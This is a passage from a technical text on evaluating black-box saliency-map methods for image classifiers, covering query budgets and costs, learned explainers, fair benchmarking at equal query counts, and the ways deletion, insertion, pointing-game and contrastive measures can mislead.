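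The error of quasi-Monte Carlo methods can shrink faster than 1/√N. If the sequence is fixed, a second run returns the same map, so the two runs agree even if the map is poor. Randomising the sequence separately for each run, for instance by adding a random shift to all its points, solves this problem. The user can then compare two complete runs, double the budget and compare again, without needing a formula to predict the result. The user can choose a starting budget from the convergence curves for Sobol and HSIC attribution, but these come from other images and networks.

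Adaptive methods choose each query based on earlier results, so half of the queries do not form a smaller version of the same search, and the user again has to run the whole method twice. If the search is not random, the user can shift the grid by half a cell or start from a different region in the second run to see whether the result depends on these choices. Both runs may still miss the same area for the same reason, as HiPe does with redundant regions.

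Regression falls in between. With paired masks, each mask and its complement must stay in the same batch. When there are about as many masks as regions, the error falls faster than the formula predicts, so it is best to start with several times as many masks as regions. Alternatively, BayesLIME provides intervals from a single batch.

Ordinary occlusion needs no such check if the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

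### Stable maps can still mislead

Agreement between batches shows that a map is precise, not that it answers the user's question.

Brunke and colleagues found that changing the fill value can change which parts of an image a RISE map highlights, even after the map has converged. They made maps with 16,384 masks each and kept only images whose maps had converged. In one photograph, changing the fill changed the number of highlighted people. In another, one fill highlighted a bird's left wing and another highlighted its feet. Both maps of the bird were stable, so comparing two batches of masks with the same fill would not have revealed that the result depended on the fill.

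*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* describes a similar problem in tissue slides, where a blank patch looks unlike real tissue and distorts the map. A second fill value is worth trying before most of the query budget is used.

Two maps can also correlate well overall but differ in which region is most important. For example, both may give the sky low scores but rank different animals first. A user who needs only the most important region should check whether the same region ranks first in both batches.

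### Time and money

If every query costs the same, the price of a map is the number of queries times the price per query. For example, at a hypothetical image API price of $1.50 per 1,000 calls, a map that takes 1,000 queries costs $1.50.

Timings in Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, give an idea of the cost on local hardware. They ran KernelSHAP with its default settings on one Nvidia V100 GPU to explain a ResNet-50, and 1,000 photographs took 1,089.5 minutes, or 65 seconds each. The default for their 196 regions is 2,440 queries, according to Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*. That works out at about 37 queries per second. The two cases compare as follows:

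| Map | Queries | API at $1.50 per 1,000 | GPU at 37 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, 8 × 8 grid | 65 | $0.10 | 1.7 seconds |
| HSIC | 764 | $1.15 | 20 seconds |
| RISE, the example above | 6,750 | $10.13 | 3 minutes |
| RISE, 8,000 masks | 8,000 | $12.00 | 3.6 minutes |

Three minutes on the GPU would cost about 5 cents at a rental price of $1 per hour, so time is usually a bigger concern than money with a local model.

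The speed of 37 queries per second is also fairly low. A GPU works much faster if it processes many masked copies at once, up to the limit of its memory. In Novello and colleagues' experiments, RISE's 8,000 queries took 8.4 seconds. Even in Jethani and colleagues' tests, KernelSHAP took only 27 seconds per image on a second dataset, with the same type of network and image size.

Methods can rank differently by time than by number of queries. Through an API, for example, an adaptive search can be slower than RISE because its queries can't all run in parallel. Comparisons with white-box methods also need to account for backward passes, which take more time and memory than forward passes. *DECAF* (You, 2026) measures how a prediction changes as two versions of an image gradually become visible. In one test, it used 18 forward passes per image, while Integrated Gradients used 16 forward and 16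 backward passes. On a vision model with about a billion parameters, DECAF matched a strong gradient-based method in less than a quarter of the time.

Which method is faster can also depend on the model. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, timed two masking methods for vision transformers, TIS and ViT-CX. TIS was slower on a model that divides each image into 196 patches (1.17 seconds per map against 0.86) but faster on one with 49 patches (0.42 seconds against 0.76). A useful comparison therefore gives the number of queries, the time, the hardware and how many queries ran at once.

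### When the same query gets different answers

Some APIs return slightly different scores for identical inputs, which adds a second source of random error and lowers the correlation between maps. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examines a similar problem in language models. It measured how irrelevant text in a prompt changed each model's accuracy on individual questions, using 20 trials per question with the text and 20 without. Effects measured from separate halves of the trials correlated at 0.73 on average on one benchmark and only 0.50 on another.

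For methods that average random masks, the two-batch check already includes this error, provided that the API doesn't return stored answers to earlier calls. Querying a new mask is more efficient than repeating an old one, because it reduces the error from choosing masks at random as well as the variation in the API's answers, and a repeat reduces only the latter.

Occlusion loses its main advantage when the API's answers vary between identical queries, because its map is no longer the same every time. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.05, a drop of 0.05 for one cell could easily be noise. Reducing the standard error of each score to 0.01 takes 25 repeats of each query, or 1,625 queries for an 8 × 8 grid and the intact image. Sending the intact image about ten times before starting gives a first estimate of the variation. Sending it again at the end can reveal whether the provider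 changed the model during the run.

Noise also makes maps from different methods look less alike than they are. *The Illusion of Robustness* gives the relation

observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ₁ρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the agreements of each method with its own repeats. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, two methods with identical estimands would still correlate at only 0.63.

### Learned explainers

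A company that needs maps for a million images may not want to pay for hundreds of queries on each. It can instead train a second network, a learned explainer, to predict the map from the image. Nearly all the queries then happen during training, and each new map takes a single pass through the explainer.

FastSHAP trains such a network to predict Shapley values. In each training step, it picks an image, a class and a random mask, and the explainer predicts a value φᵢ for every region. The loss is

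(f(z) − f(0) − Σᵢ zᵢφᵢ)²,

where f(z) is the score with the mask applied and f(0) the score with everything hidden. This is KernelSHAP's regression error, but the explainer minimises it over many images at once, so training doesn't require any finished maps. It also doesn't require gradients from the model being explained, so black-box access is enough. By default, however, FastSHAP queries a surrogate model trained to reproduce the original model's predictions from masked images. Its maps are then only as good as that surrogate.

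Training took 146.5 minutes on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, after which 1,000 maps took 0.04 minutes. The break-even point is the training time divided by the time saved per map:

146.5 / 1.09 ≈ 135 images.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, training took longer and KernelSHAP was faster, so the break-even point rises to about 1,530 images. The break-even point also depends on which method FastSHAP replaces. Occlusion with 65 queries would take about 1.7 seconds per image at the speed above, so FastSHAP would need about 5,000 Imagenette images to break even.

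FastSHAP's maps were good. Jethani and colleagues tested them on Imagenette, using versions of the deletion and insertion tests that measure a classifier's accuracy. FastSHAP scored 0.51 for deletion, where lower is better, and 0.79 for insertion, where higher is better, compared with 0.68 and 0.77 for KernelSHAP.

Covert and colleagues trained an explainer more simply, by having it predict rough KernelSHAP maps. The errors in these maps largely cancel out over many images, provided that they aren't consistently in the same direction. The trained explainer was more accurate than the maps it learned from, even when those used only 512 queries each. With the same total computation, including training, it also had a lower error than separate KernelSHAP maps for collections of 250 to 10,000 images. Training an explainer can therefore improve the maps for even a fairly small collection without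 adding computation.

Schinagl and colleagues train their explainer to optimise deletion and insertion scores directly. Training took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs, and the break-even point was about 1,000, 14,000 or 19,000 maps, depending on the method it replaced. These break-even figures correspond to elapsed time, and counting the work of all four GPUs would make them about four times as high. The method needs gradients from the model during training, so users with only black-box access can't use it.

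All these explainers need retraining when the model changes, which is a problem if an API provider updates its model often. They can also fail on inputs unlike their training data. The proof that FastSHAP can learn exact Shapley values covers only the distribution it was trained on. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied a different kind of explainer, which breaks a network's internal activations into features, and found in a small experiment that errors grew steadily as inputs moved away from the training data.

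This matters most when users are looking for unusual behaviour. If a classifier relies on a watermark in a few rare images, an explainer trained mostly on other images may highlight the object instead. The two-batch check can't detect this error, because the explainer returns the same map every time it runs on a given image.

Failures can happen on ordinary inputs too. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) shows a restaurant review that a language model classified as negative. An explanation made with many queries highlighted "not amazing", but the learned explainer missed this phrase and wrongly highlighted "Better than".

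One approach is to use extra queries only where the learned explainer is likely to be wrong. These cases can be found by training several explainers with different random seeds and checking where their predictions disagree, or by training a network to predict the error. For the inputs whose explanations are most doubtful, the final explanation is a weighted average of the learned one and one made from new queries. In the restaurant example, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.31 to 0.07.

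Explainers trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that their maps are right. A user should also compute direct maps for a random sample of new images and compare them with the learned ones, especially after a change in the camera, the hospital or the type of product.

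## Comparing methods at the same number of queries

Novello and colleagues found that HSIC with 764 queries beat RISE with 8,000 on the deletion metric, but they did not include RISE with 764 queries in the comparison. Measuring how many queries HSIC saves requires running both methods at several query counts, with everything else held fixed.

### A fair test

1. Use the same model weights, preprocessing, images, regions, fill value and target score for every method. The target score is easy to overlook. Novello and colleagues define it as a logit where they describe the explanation methods and as a probability where they describe the deletion test.
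2. Run each method at several budgets, such as 64, 128, 256 and so on up to 4,096, and plot quality against the number of queries. If the new method needs 250 queries to reach a quality that takes the old one 1,000, it saves 75% at that level. The saving may be different at another level, and the curves can cross.
3. Choose strong baselines, such as RISE with centred scores and a regression on paired masks. Include occlusion on the same grid, since it is so cheap. Tune every method with the same effort, on images that are not part of the test.
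4. Count every query that goes into a map, including those on the intact and hidden images and those that only determine signs. Divide the cost of tuning, calibration or training by the number of images. For example, 20,000 setup queries add 200 to each map for 100 images, but only 0.2 for 100,000 images. Queries for the deletion test itself don't count, unless the method uses the result to choose between maps.
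5. Repeat random methods with several seeds, and compare the methods image by image.

Comparing two methods image by image makes small differences much easier to detect. Each average deletion score in Novello and colleagues' table has a margin of error of about 0.004. If that is a standard error, and the two methods had been scored on different photographs, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 0.006, so a lead of 0.006 could easily be chance. But both methods explain the same photographs, and if their scores correlate at 0.9 across photographs, the average difference has a standard error of only 0.0018, which makes the same lead convincing.

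New methods often change both the regions and the formula, so finding out which helped takes two comparisons, one with shared regions and one with each method's best regions. Rashid and colleagues isolate the effect of the regions by comparing ShapBPT with SHAP's Partition Explainer. Both use the same formula and the same budgets, so any difference comes from how they split the image. Their comparison with LIME is harder to interpret because they set its number of regions to a fifth of the budget, which gave 20 regions with 100 queries and 200 with 1,000. A change in LIME's score could therefore come from the number of queries or the number of regions.

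### Why published scores cannot simply be lined up

Four papers give a deletion score for RISE with 8,000 masks on a ResNet-50:

| Source | Test conditions | RISE deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Sakowicz | ResNet50, 50,000 photographs | 0.0988 |
| Petsiuk and colleagues | ResNet50, original code | 0.1076 |
| Novello and colleagues | ResNet50, 1,000 photographs, black fill | 0.114 |
| Fel and colleagues | ResNet50V2, 2,000 photographs, grey fill | 0.127 |

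The scores differ by up to 0.028, which is more than three times HSIC's lead over RISE in the 2022 paper and almost five times Sobol attribution's lead in the 2021 paper. Comparing a new method's score from one paper with RISE's from another could therefore show a large improvement, or none, even if the methods don't really differ.

Novello and colleagues may have used the same network as Fel and colleagues, because they write "ResNet50" but cite the paper that introduced the second version.

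The HSIC paper seems to mix results from two experiments, because its eight scores for Sobol attribution match those in the 2021 paper. Given the margins of error, a fresh run would have at best about a one-in-five chance of reproducing any one of these scores, and a negligible chance of reproducing all eight. But the deletion score for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 changed from 0.123 to 0.138, and the one for plain gradients from 0.174 to 0.158. The most likely explanation is that Novello and colleagues reran most methods and reused the old Sobol results, which would have been available to Fel and Vigouroux, who worked on both papers. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't say so, and it adds margins of error that the 2021 paper lacks.

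If it is right, it affects the ranking. In the 2021 paper, Sobol attribution has a better deletion score than RISE on all four networks. In the 2022 paper, only RISE's scores are different, and they put RISE ahead on two of the networks, with 0.114 against 0.121 on ResNet-50 and 0.106 against 0.109 on VGG16.

Scores for baseline methods can differ even more between papers. On VGG16, LIME's deletion score was 0.1014 in Petsiuk and colleagues' tests, almost as good as RISE's, but 0.258 in Novello and colleagues' tests, much worse than RISE's. A difference that large probably comes from LIME's settings. Novello and colleagues' 2022 table gives LIME's running time but not its number of queries or superpixels, so it is weak evidence that HSIC is better than a well-tuned LIME.

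The pointing game has the same problem. For ResNet50 on PASCAL VOC, Fel and colleagues measured 89.6% for Sobol attribution and 86.4% for RISE, a lead of 3.2 points. Petsiuk and colleagues had reported 88.94% for RISE, which would reduce the lead to 0.7 points.

Papers even define the same measure differently. Li and colleagues subtract the score of the empty image from the insertion curve, while Rashid and colleagues rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1. The best insertion score for the face detector is 0.70 without either change, 0.60 with the subtraction and 0.75 with the rescaling.

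### What each measure rewards

If regions don't interact and both tests use the same fill, deletion and insertion rank all maps in the same order. The score with some regions visible plus the score with only the others visible then equals the intact score plus the fully hidden score, so a map's deletion score is that total minus its insertion score. If the two tests rank maps differently, the cause must be interactions or different fills.

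The face detector shows how this happens. The order A, B, D, C wrongly puts the background ahead of the second eye, but it has the same insertion score as A, B, C, D, 0.70, because the mouth and one eye are enough for the detector's full score. The deletion scores differ, at 0.40 for A, B, C, D and 0.50 for A, B, D, C, because the detector's score stays up until both eyes are gone. A map therefore does well on insertion if it ranks one sufficient set of regions first, but to do well on deletion it must rank every redundant copy early.

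Novello and colleagues attribute this to deletion favouring sharp maps and insertion favouring spread-out ones. The shape of the pieces probably also contributes. Removing many small pieces damages textures all over an object, but showing the same pieces on an empty background gives a network little to recognise.

This also makes a random order of pixels a misleading baseline. Removing scattered pixels damages the whole image, so the score falls quickly even though the order contains no information about the model. In Fel and colleagues' tests on EfficientNet, random pixels had a better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.124 against 0.130). This may be why occlusion looked worse than chance on this network even after correcting for a possible sign error. A fairer control is a random order of the same regions, or a map made for a different photograph.

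**Fill values.** Missingness bias affects the maps and every measure based on masking. The choice of fill can also change which method scores best, as it did when Luo and colleagues tested LEG and KernelSHAP with four ways of masking. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, found consistent trends with black, blurred and noisy fills, but most of the gaps between the methods they compared were large. When methods have similar scores, it is safer to test at least two fills and treat the ranking as unsettled if it changes.

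**The pointing game** doesn't depend on a fill, but Fel and colleagues point out that it breaks down when the prediction is wrong, which is when people most need an explanation. It is also too easy on photographs with a large central object. A harder subset of PASCAL VOC is better for separating real maps from a guess, because the success rate of always pointing at the centre drops from 69.6% to 42.4%, while that of RISE on ResNet50 only drops from 86.4% to 78.8%.

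**μFidelity** checks whether summed saliency predicts the drop in the score, but it is noisy. For ResNet-50, Novello and colleagues report 0.182 for RISE, 0.202 for HSIC with 764 queries and 0.230 for Sobol attribution, each with a margin of about 0.034, which is too large to rank them. μFidelity also favours additive maps. It hides 20% of the pixels at a time, so a linear regression on masks that hide 20% of the regions would do well almost by definition.

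### When the test repeats the method

A method has an advantage if it makes its map from the same kind of masking that the test uses. You's paper on DECAF gives a clear example. One test divides ImageNet photographs into 16 patches, removes each patch once and ranks the patches by the effect on the model. The quality of a map is its rank correlation with this order. A second test uses FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial bird images, and replaces parts of the bird in a different way from the one DECAF uses to make its maps. These are averages over three networks:

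| Method | Queries per ImageNet photograph | ImageNet, patch removal | FunnyBirds, part replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 512 | 0.447 | 0.299 |
| RISE | 512 | 0.179 | 0.302 |
| DECAF, final stage only | about 17 | 0.371 | 0.324 |
| DECAF, 5 stages | about 85 | 0.367 | 0.403 |
| DECAF, 9 stages | about 153 | 0.379 | 0.406 |

(The counts for DECAF assume one query per stage for the intact image and for each of the 16 copies with a patch removed, which fits the reported running times.)

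KernelSHAP scores highest on ImageNet, where it removes the same patches as the test, but slightly below RISE on FunnyBirds. The paper lists it separately for this reason. DECAF's final stage also repeats the ImageNet test, and using nine stages instead of only the last one adds just 0.007 there, compared with 0.083 on FunnyBirds.

Ordinary occlusion would do even better on the ImageNet test. With the same patches, fill and target score, it would reproduce the reference order and score a perfect 1 after 17 queries. DECAF's final stage makes similar comparisons but uses only the size of each change, not its direction, which may be why it reaches only 0.371.

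This kind of match is sometimes appropriate. If the user wants to know what happens when one patch disappears, a method that measures exactly this is the right choice. But the result doesn't show that the method works well for other questions.

Methods that search for a good ordering, such as PhaseWin, have a more direct advantage, and their high insertion scores mainly show that the search works. A more informative test would use a fill not used during the search, a different division into regions, or a measure that the search doesn't optimise.

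### Models with a known answer

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by explaining a model whose workings they know. Rashid and colleagues use a formula in place of a network. If G is the set of pixels in the object's outline and S is the set of visible pixels, the target score is

f(S) = |S ∩ G| / |G|,

the share of the object that is visible. The correct map gives every object pixel the same value and every background pixel 0. The best possible test scores are also known. For an object that covers 20% of the image, they are 0.10 for deletion and 0.90 for insertion.

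On 574 photographs, ShapBPT scored better than SHAP's Partition Explainer with 100, 500 and 1,000 queries. Rashid and colleagues also compared the methods across a range of 100 to 2,000 queries and found that the Partition Explainer needed many more queries for similar results. Both methods used the same formula and model, so this is good evidence that dividing an image along colour edges finds an object's outline with fewer queries.

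The experiment is described as fully unbiased, but it favours some methods in two ways. First, the model uses the whole object, which gives an advantage to methods whose regions follow the object's edges. That advantage would be smaller if the model relied on a car's wheels or the road beneath it. Second, the model has no interactions between parts of the image. ShapBPT uses queries to measure each part with its neighbours hidden and visible, which makes no difference here. Occlusion would measure the effect of every cell on an 8 × 8 grid exactly with 65 queries, but the comparison included neither occlusion nor RISE. The experiment therefore tests how well a method finds outlines, and a method that badly handles redundant features, such as a pair of eyes, could still win.

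Boolean formulae, which combine true and false values with operators such as AND and OR, do have interactions. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, generate random formulae and compute the correct importance of each variable. They use a quantity called the degree of responsibility,

r = 1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before this variable becomes decisive. For example, a Boolean version of the face detector could be "A AND (B OR C)", with all three variables true. Changing A alone makes the formula false, so its responsibility is 1. B matters only after C has changed, so its responsibility is ½, and the same is true of C.

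But the correct answer depends on how relevance is defined. An earlier benchmark by Tritscher and colleagues counted a variable as relevant only if changing it alone changed the result, so neither variable matters in "true OR true", just as occlusion gives 0 to both eyes. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues argue that both matter. Shapley values give a third answer. In "A AND (B OR C)", they assign 67% of the credit to A and 17% each to B and C, while responsibility gives shares of 50%, 25% and 25%. An exact Shapley calculation would therefore lose points on this benchmark even though it contains no error.

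Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues' method, B-ReX, estimates responsibility, so a test that uses responsibility as the truth favors it. On formulae in which making a variable true can push the result either way, its accuracy at finding the most important variables ranged from 0.34 to 0.78. Shapley values reached 0.15 to 0.40, and KernelSHAP never exceeded 0.04. The gap between the last two is suspicious because KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. Ten variables have only 1,024 combinations, so KernelSHAP could query all of them and return the exact values. Its low accuracy probably comes from its settings or from how the test handles ties.

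Known formulae are most useful for finding such errors. Given the formula, a researcher can compute each method's estimand exactly and separate sampling error from a difference in definition. Formulae are less informative about photographs, because a half-hidden photograph is unlike anything most classifiers have seen, while every combination of true and false is a normal input for a Boolean model. Real networks may also rely on many more regions, with interactions that nobody would think to include in a toy formula.

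Another type of test uses a real network but controls its data. Li and colleagues extend a collection in which objects from MSCOCO are pasted into unrelated scenes. For each map, they compute the average saliency inside the object's outline. If a network has learned to name only the scene, high saliency on the pasted object is probably a false positive. The network could still have learned something about the objects, so the correct map is known only approximately.

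### Randomising the weights

Fel and colleagues tested Sobol attribution on Inception V3 with the same weight-randomisation check that Luo and colleagues used for LEG. Randomising the weights changed the maps, so the method passed.

Passing the randomisation check is weak evidence for any black-box method, as it was for LEG. A method that ranked every region in reverse would also pass, and so would RISE with far too few masks. The check is more useful for finding artefacts. If the randomised network returns nearly the same score for every input, any pattern left in the map, such as a bright centre caused by overlapping windows, comes from the method itself.

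Users with only black-box access can't change the model's weights, but if the masks were random and independent, they can shuffle the scores. They randomly reassign the original scores among the original masks and compute the map again. This breaks any link between masks and scores, so the new map contains only noise and artefacts. They can repeat this a thousand times without extra queries. If the highest value in the real map is no higher than the highest values in most of the shuffled maps, the run provides little evidence that the model relies on the region around that value.

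### Supporting, opposing and fragile responses

Most measures add up how much a model's output changes, whatever the reason. DECAF divides this total into three parts. It starts with two versions of an image, such as the original and a copy with a different background, and makes both visible in stages from the same blank or blurred image. Let r(t) be the difference between the model's scores for the two versions at stage t, and let d be the difference when both are fully visible. Then:

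- if d is close to 0, the whole response |r(t)| counts as fragility;
- otherwise, a response with the same sign as d counts as evidence;
- and a response with the opposite sign counts as contradiction.

For example, if the differences at three stages are −0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average evidence is 0.17 and the average contradiction is 0.03. If the last difference is 0 instead of 0.3, the average response is 0.1, and all of it counts as fragility.

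In You's tests, these parts matched separately measured behaviour well. One group of networks learned to recognise shapes in images where the colour of the wall revealed the answer. Across 52 saved versions of these networks, the evidence for the wall minus the evidence for the shape correlated at 0.936 with vulnerability to reversing the colours. In another experiment, on 30 networks, contradiction correlated at 0.961 with how often an effect on the label reversed in a new context, while the total response correlated at −0.036.

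The results also depended on how the images were revealed. On ImageNet-9, a collection that places the same objects on different backgrounds, revealing the image patch by patch instead of gradually unblurring it increased the total response by about 80%. Evidence barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. Model rankings by total response also differed greatly between the two methods, with correlations of only 0.17 and 0.26 in two tests, compared with 0.86 and 0.77 for rankings by evidence. Deletion and insertion scores also depend on a series of partly hidden images, so a difference between two models' scores may reflect how the models handle such images, not how good their maps are.

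One ImageNet-9 result is hard to reconcile with the definitions. When a pair's final difference is negligible, evidence and contradiction are both 0, so fragility and the total response should be equal. Yet for identifying the unstable pairs among these, fragility reportedly scores 0.878 and the total response 0.433, where 0.5 is chance. The comparison may have included other pairs or used a different threshold.

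A fragile response can also be important. In the face detector, removing one eye from the full image changes nothing, so d is 0. When the image is revealed region by region, that eye adds 0.4 if the other eye is still hidden. DECAF would classify all of this 0.4 as fragility, even though the detector uses both eyes. The paper acknowledges that fragility can have several causes, and redundancy should be one of them.

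### Scoring a map by the user's question

A map that explains why a model labels a photograph "sports car" may be a poor explanation of why the label is "sports car" and not "convertible". Elisha and colleagues therefore classify questions by whether they concern one answer or a contrast between two, and by whether they involve a single class or a group, such as all cars. They propose four measures for the questions that ordinary deletion doesn't cover.

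The test for a contrast between two classes uses a map of the evidence for "convertible" over "sports car" and blacks out the most salient 10% to 90% of the pixels in nine steps. The measure is the area under the curve of p(sports car) − p(convertible), so it is high if removing the evidence for "convertible" leaves "sports car" much more probable than "convertible". Another measure uses the average drop in probability across all the classes in a group.

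The ranking of two methods can reverse when the question changes. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, Integrated Gradients had a better deletion score than SHAP (18.45 against 20.29, where lower is better). But SHAP did better on all four new measures, including the contrast between two classes (15.91 against 13.48) and the measure for a whole group (33.16 against 27.64). Elisha and colleagues adapted the methods to each question, which may explain part of the difference. They didn't test occlusion or RISE.

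They also conclude from the higher scores for groups that groups are easier to explain than single classes. But the four measures average different quantities, so their values aren't on a common scale.

Testing several questions takes few extra queries if the API returns every class probability, because the same set of random masks can be used for all of them. The deletion test can also reuse queries wherever two maps remove the same regions. A fair comparison would give every method the same target score for each question and test the resulting maps with that score. Otherwise, a method tuned for "sports car" alone could lose because its map was tested with a different score.
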